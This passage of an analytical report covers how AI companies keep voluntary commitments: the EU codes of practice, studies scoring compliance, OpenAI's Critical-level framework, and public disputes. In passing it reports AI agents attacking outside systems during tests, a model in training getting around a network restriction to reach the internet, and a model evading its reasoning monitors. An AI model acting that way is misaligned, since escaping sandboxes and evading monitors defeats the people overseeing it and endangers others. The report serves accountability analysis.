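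YouTube, Google Search, Google Ads, LinkedIn and Bing gave up every commitment to cooperate with fact-checkers, according to Democracy Reporting International. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, argued that the fact-checking chapter was out of proportion to the risks on its platform. That is arguable for a site where people mostly discuss work, but it would be a weak argument for YouTube. TikTok stayed in the chapter but made its commitments conditional on other platforms subscribing, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network reported. This is a competitor clause, like those in the AI companies' safety frameworks, and Google's departure gave TikTok a reason to invoke it.

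Legal consequences are one likely cause of the cuts. Under the DSA, auditors check each year whether a platform honors the commitments it has accepted, so dropping a commitment takes it out of the audit. Platforms do have a reason to keep the commitments, because full adherence may count as a suitable way to reduce risk, according to EUbusiness. But an EU official stressed that signing brings no "presumption of innocence", as Digital Journal reported. A platform that stays out of a commitment must show that its own measures are at least as effective, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. Many companies would probably rather defend their own methods than fail an audit.

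Politics is a rival explanation. The Commission published the new lists on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump took office. Earlier that month Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called EU rules censorship and announced that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States. However, none of Meta's services left the fact-checking chapter entirely. Some of the cuts to commitments on political advertising also have a more innocent explanation, because a separate EU regulation on that subject was due to apply from October 2025.

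EFCSN (2025) objected that the platforms were retracting promises they had made only two years earlier, just as the code became an official instrument. An official quoted by Digital Journal conceded that if Meta wanted to leave as well, "we cannot force them to stay".

The code still operates in its reduced form. In September 2026 Google, Meta and TikTok published reports for the first half of the year, according to Medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen* (2026). Meta reported removing 5,455,002 advertisements, of which 67,225, or about 1.2%, broke its rules on misinformation or inauthentic behavior. Medienmanager points out that these figures don't show how much Meta missed or how many people saw it. Now that the platforms have reported for a full year, the Commission plans to discuss their commitments with them but has set no date.

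The code is also useful in a crisis. In August 2026, when false posts spread about migrant crossings into Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa, the Commission used it to connect Meta and TikTok with fact-checkers. The platforms still decided whether to remove a post, according to EFE's *Bruselas reconoce que su ley digital no cubre los bulos*.

### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The EU tied its AI code to a law, the AI Act, from the start. Thirteen independent experts drafted the text, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission published the three-chapter code on 10 July 2025 and then confirmed, together with the AI Board of national representatives, that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

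- **Transparency** applies to every provider of general-purpose AI models. It includes a standard form on which a company documents its model for regulators and for businesses that build on it.
- **Copyright** also applies to every provider and covers the policy each must have for complying with EU copyright law.
- **Safety and Security** applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. It has ten commitments, including a safety framework of the kind that many of the same companies had already promised in Seoul.

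Much of the code makes general legal duties specific. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines, such as five days for a first report after a signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. An official can easily check whether a signatory met a five-day deadline, but the two could disagree about whether a delay was "undue".

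What a company gains depends on how much of the code it signs, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

| What the company signed | Example | How it shows that it meets the Act | What it can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chapters | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | It follows the code | Enforcement that focuses on whether it follows the code |
| One chapter | xAI | It follows the code on safety and uses other adequate means for transparency and copyright | The easier route for safety only |
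| Nothing | Meta | Other adequate means, for instance a comparison of its own measures with those in the code | Possibly more requests for information and for access to its models |

Signing has smaller benefits too. The Commission's AI Office said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they couldn't carry out every measure immediately. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories have a say in how to apply the code through a Signatory Taskforce that the AI Office chairs. Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates its creation to 2 February 2026. Members discussed specific safety and copyright measures at its fourth meeting, in July, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

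### Who signed, and who disappeared from the list

Some 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for these models began, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The company said that it supported AI safety, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported, but it considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. Three weeks later it published the framework from which it had removed its specific capability thresholds. Whether this breached the chapter is hard to judge from outside, since a signatory gives its full framework to the AI Office and may publish only a summary.

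Meta had refused to sign in July. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act, and that this overreach would slow the development of advanced AI in Europe. He had a point about scope. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and test them against attacks, but it doesn't expressly require them to bring in outsiders. The code does, with exceptions. His point about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses the code must still explain to the AI Office how its own measures comply with the Act, and the Office suggests comparing those measures with the code.

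The list of full signatories has since shrunk from 28 names, in an earlier copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, to 21 on the Commission's page of 1 August 2026. Eight names were gone, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The page has no explanation for the changes. The eight may have withdrawn, or officials may have removed organizations that don't provide general-purpose models and so had no reason to sign. The second seems more likely, because none of the eight is a well-known model developer. But removing names without explanation makes the list a poor public record of promises, since a withdrawal by Google would look the same.

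All the large signatories remained, and the list was the same on 9 September, after the AI Office had begun to use its new powers. Meta was still not on it, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could advise companies but not compel them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model in the EU. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

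The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but this can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

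One set of questions, on training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Another, on safety, outside testing and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler infers that the office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, companies that rejected the code are still being judged against it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described testing by external experts as an obligation under the Act, though the requirement is spelled out in the code.

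The first real dispute concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the full code. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had attacked three organizations during tests. The AI Office questioned both companies in October and again on 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The reporting duty had therefore worked only in part, even for companies that had accepted the code's more precise version of it.

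Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. Under the Safety and Security chapter, signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. This makes it awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic to argue that testing is outside the AI Office's remit. But the commitment may not settle the legal question, since the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, and a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope.

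In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Signing had not protected either company from scrutiny, although a company that hadn't signed would also have faced questions about the same attacks.

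### How the AI code can change

By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not issued a revised code. It may propose one when technology or risks change, and the AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by about July 2027. The Office will share any new version with the signatories and invite them to sign it, as their old signatures don't carry over. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

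Each new version of the code gives every company a chance to reconsider. A company that dislikes the new text can decline to sign it without announcing that it is leaving. The FAQ has no rule for a company that keeps to the old version. That company's signature would presumably lose much of its value once the Commission regarded only the new text as adequate.

*An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the code as a bridge to formal European standards, which are due in August 2027 at the earliest. So its sponsors never intended it to last indefinitely. If the standards address the same issues, the code could end because it has served its purpose.

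The meaning of the current text can also change without a new version. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8, which requires a company to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The report interprets the commitment with the usual methods of EU law and turns it into a checklist. It distinguishes four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the company's own policy. The Commission's interpretation, by contrast, is public, and a company that disagrees can publish a better argument.

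### Does a legal backstop make a code durable?

The record so far suggests that a law keeps companies' names on a code better than it keeps their commitments.

| Company | Disinformation code | General-Purpose AI Code |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Stayed; three services gave up all cooperation with fact-checkers | Signed all chapters |
| Microsoft | Stayed; LinkedIn and Bing did the same | Signed all chapters |
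| Meta | Stayed | Refused |
| TikTok | Stayed, with its commitments to fact-checkers conditional on other platforms | Owner ByteDance not on the list |
| Musk's companies | Twitter left in 2023 | xAI signed one chapter |

Twitter is the only large platform to have left the disinformation code altogether. The others stayed even when the code became subject to yearly audits, but they cut their commitments by almost a third just before the audits began. This suggests that legal force doesn't simply make promises firmer. The most likely explanation is that the law increased the risk of breaking a commitment much more than the risk of dropping one.

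Meta's conduct is the best evidence that a law can help keep a voluntary practice in place. Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with Community Notes. Yet Medienmanager reports that it had not introduced Community Notes in the European Economic Area by the end of June 2026, and it was working with European fact-checkers that August. The EU's Digital Services Act is a plausible reason for the difference, although Meta may also have wanted to try the new system in one market first. If the law did make the difference, it did so through its general duty to reduce risks, since nothing in the code forced Meta to stay.

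The evidence from AI is thinner. The large signatories stayed through the first requests for information, but the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, so they don't know how much signing could cost them. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would better test whether signatories stay, especially if the Commission used their commitments under the code as evidence against them. Other companies might then conclude that refusing to sign, as Meta did, was cheaper.

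The AI code has one advantage over its predecessor, which let platforms drop individual measures, often in a document that few people read. An AI company can opt out only of whole chapters. A signatory that objects to the five-day deadline for reporting breaches, for instance, has to meet it, miss it, or give up the entire Safety and Security chapter.

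## Do companies do what they have endorsed?

Officials at the EU's AI Office can demand documents from a company that has signed the AI code. Anyone else checking whether a company keeps its commitments mostly has to rely on what the company publishes, so it is much easier to study what companies disclose than what they do. A company can protect its models well and publish nothing about it, or publish a reassuring statement about protections that don't work.

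Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the eight July 2023 commitments on disclosure, using material the companies had published by the end of 2024. The signatories include Apple, which joined in July 2024.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The White House text had no test for whether a company had met a commitment. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the text. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a program for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

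A company earned a point if its own published material showed that it did what the question described. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

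The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and no other company scored above 53%. Apple was last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Eight companies passed because they made no audio or image models |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do; five reported safety evaluations |
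| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the item on helping citizens understand AI |
| Testing by simulated attack | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk the text lists |
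| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because the study is inconsistent about Palantir, a data-analysis company. The text lists Palantir among the companies with no points for security, but the results table gives it full marks. This accounts for the whole difference between 17% and 23%, and security is the weakest area either way.

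Companies have good reason to say little about security, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company met each of the three questions on weights, so others could probably disclose more without much danger. Some of the zeros also have an innocent explanation, because several signatories mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

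A commitment that didn't apply to a company could lower its score for security and raise its score for marking content. Without the questions on marking content, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%.

### What the scores leave out

A company gets the point for describing restrictions on access to its weights, even if it doesn't enforce them, but gets no point if it keeps its promise to restrict access and never mentions it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything.

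The scores for public reporting come closest to measuring compliance, because publishing is what the companies promised to do. More than a year after most of them signed, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had reported safety evaluations of their models. Outsiders can also see when a company publishes late, which led to a dispute in 2025 over Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The public reporting scores are therefore better evidence of broken promises than the low security scores.

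Vague promises are often easier to meet, but scorers have to decide what counts as meeting them. The text says only that companies will work on "protecting children", so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point because it works with two child-protection organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. But only two companies got the point for "empowering trust and safety teams", which is also vague, because the scorers looked for evidence that a team had real resources or authority.

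Companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. The July group had slightly longer to publish, but both groups had over 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap reflects who signed first more than what signing achieved. The study has no baseline from before the pledge, and some of the points reward things that companies would do anyway, such as describing what their models can do, which every company does because it helps to sell them.

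By scoring every company on its flagship model, Wang and colleagues also held the July signatories to more than those companies had strictly promised. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Inflection signed in July and scored 37%, but if its flagship never surpassed GPT-4, the commitments about particular models didn't apply to it.

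Several companies have published their own accounts of how they meet the commitments. Meta says that it shares information by publishing documents about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues credited these documents under public reporting but not under information sharing, which they counted only when it went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cites its bug bounty program as evidence that it encourages outsiders to report flaws, but it doesn't say that the program covers its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no point.

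Meta has a reasonable case, because the commitment in the White House text is to "work toward" sharing information, and the text doesn't say that the information must be non-public. Salesforce's case is weaker, since the text explicitly mentions AI systems. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but add that it doesn't show whether those actions are enough.

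### How many Seoul signatories have published a framework?

The Seoul promise is easier to check because each signatory had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly met the deadline, since they had published theirs by the end of 2024. xAI is a borderline case because it released only a draft, on the day the summit opened.

The published totals cover all companies with frameworks, whether or not they signed in Seoul, and don't show how many signatories were on time. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies in 2025. Bengio and colleagues also counted twelve, those that published or updated a framework that year, and Zhu's 2026 collection covers twelve developers, so the number has apparently not grown.

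At least four of the sixteen companies that first signed in Seoul had not published a framework, even if all twelve published frameworks came from that group. The shortfall could be larger, because some of the twelve may have come from companies that signed later or never signed. It could also be smaller than it looks, since signatories of the EU code may publish only a summary.

### What the frameworks score

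A company can meet the Seoul deadline by publishing a framework, however little it contains. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would still score only 54%.

| Area | Median score | Best practice from any company |
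|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from other industries, while methods for analyzing the risks of advanced AI are still immature. Only Anthropic describes in detail a role like executive risk officer, and the median score on this criterion is zero. Seven companies score zero on involving internal auditors. All twelve score below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, because they use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition.

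A score of 18% reflects how a company's text compares with what an outsider might expect from aviation or nuclear power, industries that have had decades to develop their methods. It doesn't measure how safe the company is or what share of its promises it keeps. Stelling and colleagues concede that the comparison makes low scores natural. They also scored whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is.

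But low scores make compliance harder to judge. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep its promise without pausing. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may currently work better as tools for companies' own use than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

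Anthropic scored 80% in the White House study and 34% in the study by Stelling and colleagues, while Cohere scored 43% and 8%. The White House study required only some published evidence for a point, whereas Stelling and colleagues measured the companies' texts against standards from demanding industries. Neither study's scores show how often the companies do what they say. Precise commitments can also make a company look worse in some respects. Anthropic could report missing a deadline by three days in 2024 only because its policy had a deadline, and a company with a vaguer framework would have had nothing to report.

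### What OpenAI's framework required at the Critical level

A conditional promise is best tested when its condition is met, as happened in 2026 when OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal.

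OpenAI had committed to several steps for such a model. The strictest was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes safeguards for the lower High level but does not yet specify those for Critical.

| What version 2 says about Critical models | What OpenAI did | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards of a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that missed its new security requirements and continued work that met them | Depends on when the duty began and what "specified" means |
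| Have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm during development | Isolated its test environments, encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all use of Astra with tools | It took the measures, but only OpenAI has judged whether they are enough |
| Have such safeguards before release | Released Astra with monitoring and stronger refusals; limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group | The same |
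| Publish test results and the reasons for release | Published a system card and dated its later corrections | Yes |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches this level | Published no new version before Astra reached it | No, although this was an expectation and not a promise |

### What OpenAI did in August and September 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI deserves credit for announcing this before it was sure, since a company that wanted to avoid its own rule could have waited for more tests.

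By 18 August some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, but OpenAI wrote that a significant number of other tasks were still on hold. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run lasted until 28 August, when the new requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later.

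Whether OpenAI obeyed the halting rule depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI already had safeguards that it considered sufficient, so it never had to stop. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI should arguably have stopped all work on Astra until it had settled the Critical standard, but it didn't. The framework gives some support to the earlier date, because it requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level. But it doesn't say that a forecast triggers the halt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported at the time that OpenAI would follow its framework by slowing development, which is less than halting it.

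OpenAI could also defend itself by pointing to the word "specified". The rule requires the company to specify safeguards, but not to publish them, show that they work or have anyone else approve them. OpenAI listed its stricter security measures on 7 August, so it could say it had specified the standard on the day the question arose. It was more cautious than this reading requires, because it kept work on hold until the work met the new requirements.

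It is also hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to the framework. In August OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results, but on 1 September it described its two-week pause in reinforcement learning as following the attack, which involved models other than Astra. A company with no framework might also have paused after such an attack. OpenAI's stricter treatment of Astra is better evidence that the framework affected its actions, because the company justified that treatment by citing the framework's Critical threshold.

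OpenAI released Astra to ordinary users but at first gave its most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also used safeguards that it warned might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work was unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

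OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards is detailed but comes mostly from its own tests. In one set of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also tested whether a model given a very difficult task would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

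OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also contains results that count against the release. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misbehavior, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting. This much uncertainty is hard to reconcile with "sufficiently minimize", but the framework gives no figure for what is sufficient and leaves the decision to the company's leadership, overseen by a board committee.

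Less than three weeks after the release, a model in training got around a network restriction and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's November account. This suggests that the requirements OpenAI relied on when it restarted its largest run in August were not yet adequate for all its training. The framework's rule for failing safeguards is to check the evidence and review whether they suffice, so the 11-day stop went further than the framework required.

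The Critical level was becoming less exceptional. In late October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a second Critical model, to outside developers and to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users of two of its products. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that Terra kept Astra's protections and cost developers half as much as the model it replaced. OpenAI's suggested uses included entering invoices into accounting software. Version 2 doesn't prohibit such a release if the safeguards are good enough. However, it also says that Critical models "should be treated with extreme caution", and its readers would probably not have expected OpenAI to sell one cheaply for office work. OpenAI did hold back a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

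### Evaluators who can see conduct

Outsiders need to see more than system cards to find out whether OpenAI's controls work as it describes them. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which evaluate or analyze AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators will be able to question staff and use some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

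In September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that its agreements with them fall short of that pledge. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, which requires only an independent assessment of its controls, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The company says that this is a first phase and that longer embedded engagements will follow. So it has probably met the Accord's requirement, but it has not yet fulfilled Altman's pledge.

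The agreements also limit what the public will learn. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

Apollo can't publish a claim based on what employees said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo may have to find the logs before reporting it. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement and explain how that limits its conclusions.

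## How do people dispute an endorsement or a claim of compliance?

Apollo Research can look for broken promises from inside OpenAI, but most people who dispute an AI company's claims must rely on public records. They argue about four things, and evidence that settles one is often irrelevant to the others.

| Subject of the dispute | Question | Evidence that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What did the company promise? | The text in force at the time, and any official interpretation |
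| Breach | Did the company break the promise? | That text and a dated record of what the company did |
| Sincerity | Did an endorser mean it? | What the endorser did and lobbied for afterwards |
| Signature | Did the named person or company sign, and with what authority? | Confirmation from the person or company |

A company can accept every fact in a complaint and still deny that it broke its promise, by interpreting the promise differently. Google and OpenAI have both answered complaints this way.

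### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, to the public as "experimental", without publishing a safety report. About three weeks later it published a model card, a short document on a model's abilities, limits and test results, and at the end of April it published a fuller version.

In late August, 60 members of the UK Parliament from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organized the letter, and TIME first reported it. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through its usual safety checks. In the spring, it had said that the model was still an experimental release and that it would publish a model card once the model became generally available.

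Google's defense depends on what counts as a release. People could already misuse the model in March, whatever Google called the release, so the parliamentarians had the better argument about the purpose of a safety report. Their argument from the Seoul text was weaker, because it commits companies to public transparency about how they carry out their promises but doesn't require a report on each model or set a date for one. The White House commitments of 2023 would have supported their case better. Google promised there to report on significant new public releases, including the safety tests, though that text doesn't set a deadline either.

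The parliamentarians seem to have seen the problem, because they also asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, and to publish its reports on a set timetable. Google didn't take up either request in its reply, and the Seoul text has no complaints procedure for pursuing them. That November, Google published Gemini 3 Pro's model card on the day it launched the model. The criticism may have contributed, but so may the fact that Google was no longer calling its launch experimental.

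The body with the strongest grounds for complaint sometimes doesn't complain publicly. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had not received access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Asked about this, the Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other developers. The institute relies on companies' goodwill for access, which gives the government a reason to keep any complaint private.

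### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The company said in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Sam Altman was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework."

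Within days the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed Anthropic's deleted web page, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group argued that at the High level, the framework requires safeguards against the model itself going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had announced safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced features, measures that mainly address misuse by people. The Midas Project said the safeguards against a rogue model were missing, and that OpenAI had therefore also broken SB 53, California's law on AI safety practices.

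OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but called its own wording "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

The interpretation makes some sense, because a model that can break into computers but loses track of its aims after a few minutes is less likely to cause serious harm on its own initiative. But OpenAI settled the ambiguity in its own favor, in a document it published with the model, so anyone who had read only the framework beforehand would not have known about the condition. The system card also describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution".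 That may not be the autonomy OpenAI had in mind, but a reader would want to know how the two differ.

No authority has publicly decided who was right. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and OpenAI maintained that it was complying with the law. OpenAI could have ended the argument about future models by publishing a new version of the framework that stated the condition.

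The same framework caused another dispute in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the model looked "awfully like" it met the definition of Critical, the level above High, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, thought the model met the definition on a plain reading of the framework, and pointed to how long the system had operated independently. OpenAI answered indirectly on 1 September, when it named Astra as its first Critical model, implying that the models behind the July attack had not reached that level.

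### "Pacing the Frontier" and what its endorsers did next

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of technology companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI, The Straits Times reported in *‘They’re playing with our lives’*. Dario Amodei signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. The signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

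It is hard to show from this text that any endorser was insincere. The signatories asked governments to act because they thought acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, so a company that endorses the statement and keeps racing is doing what they predicted. It makes more sense to ask whether the endorsers used their influence to get a slowdown, and whether they took the smaller steps they could take without one.

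| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| August | Was strengthening its controls after its models broke into outside systems during tests | Halted training of its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls |
| September | Amodei called for a slower pace; Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators | Altman agreed and promised the same; its chief scientist urged "extreme caution" |
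| October | Told investors that each new Claude model speeds up work on the next | Released a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra |
| November | Disclosed the length of its delay to a training run and asked for a law that includes speed limits | Signed agreements with four outside evaluators that fall short of Altman's promise |

Both companies slowed some work, but OpenAI's halt in August is poor evidence that its endorsement mattered, because it followed the Hugging Face attack. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, so that delay is somewhat better evidence.

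Anthropic's lobbying was slower to match its endorsement. It gave a few congressional offices a draft federal AI safety bill that had no provisions on pacing, and someone passed a version to the press that autumn. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the omission was partly because ideas like those in Amodei's essay were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, called it "a very bad sign" that Anthropic was still offering such a text in September, since the draft a company circulates is normally what it is asking for.

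Cimino's explanation is fair with respect to drafting. A legal limit on the pace of AI progress needs a measure of pace, and Anthropic had rewritten its own measure several times that year. But the company had endorsed a government-backed slowdown in July, so it could at least have told the offices that a section on pacing was coming. By the end of November, Amodei was publicly asking for one.

The endorsers also disagreed, at least in emphasis, about what they had endorsed. In July the signatories wanted governments to back a global effort to slow automated AI development. Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He defined it as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirming this. Under that definition, a company could endorse pacing and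 still train its next model on schedule if its safety work was ready. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, because Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might get ahead wouldn't apply to such a pause.

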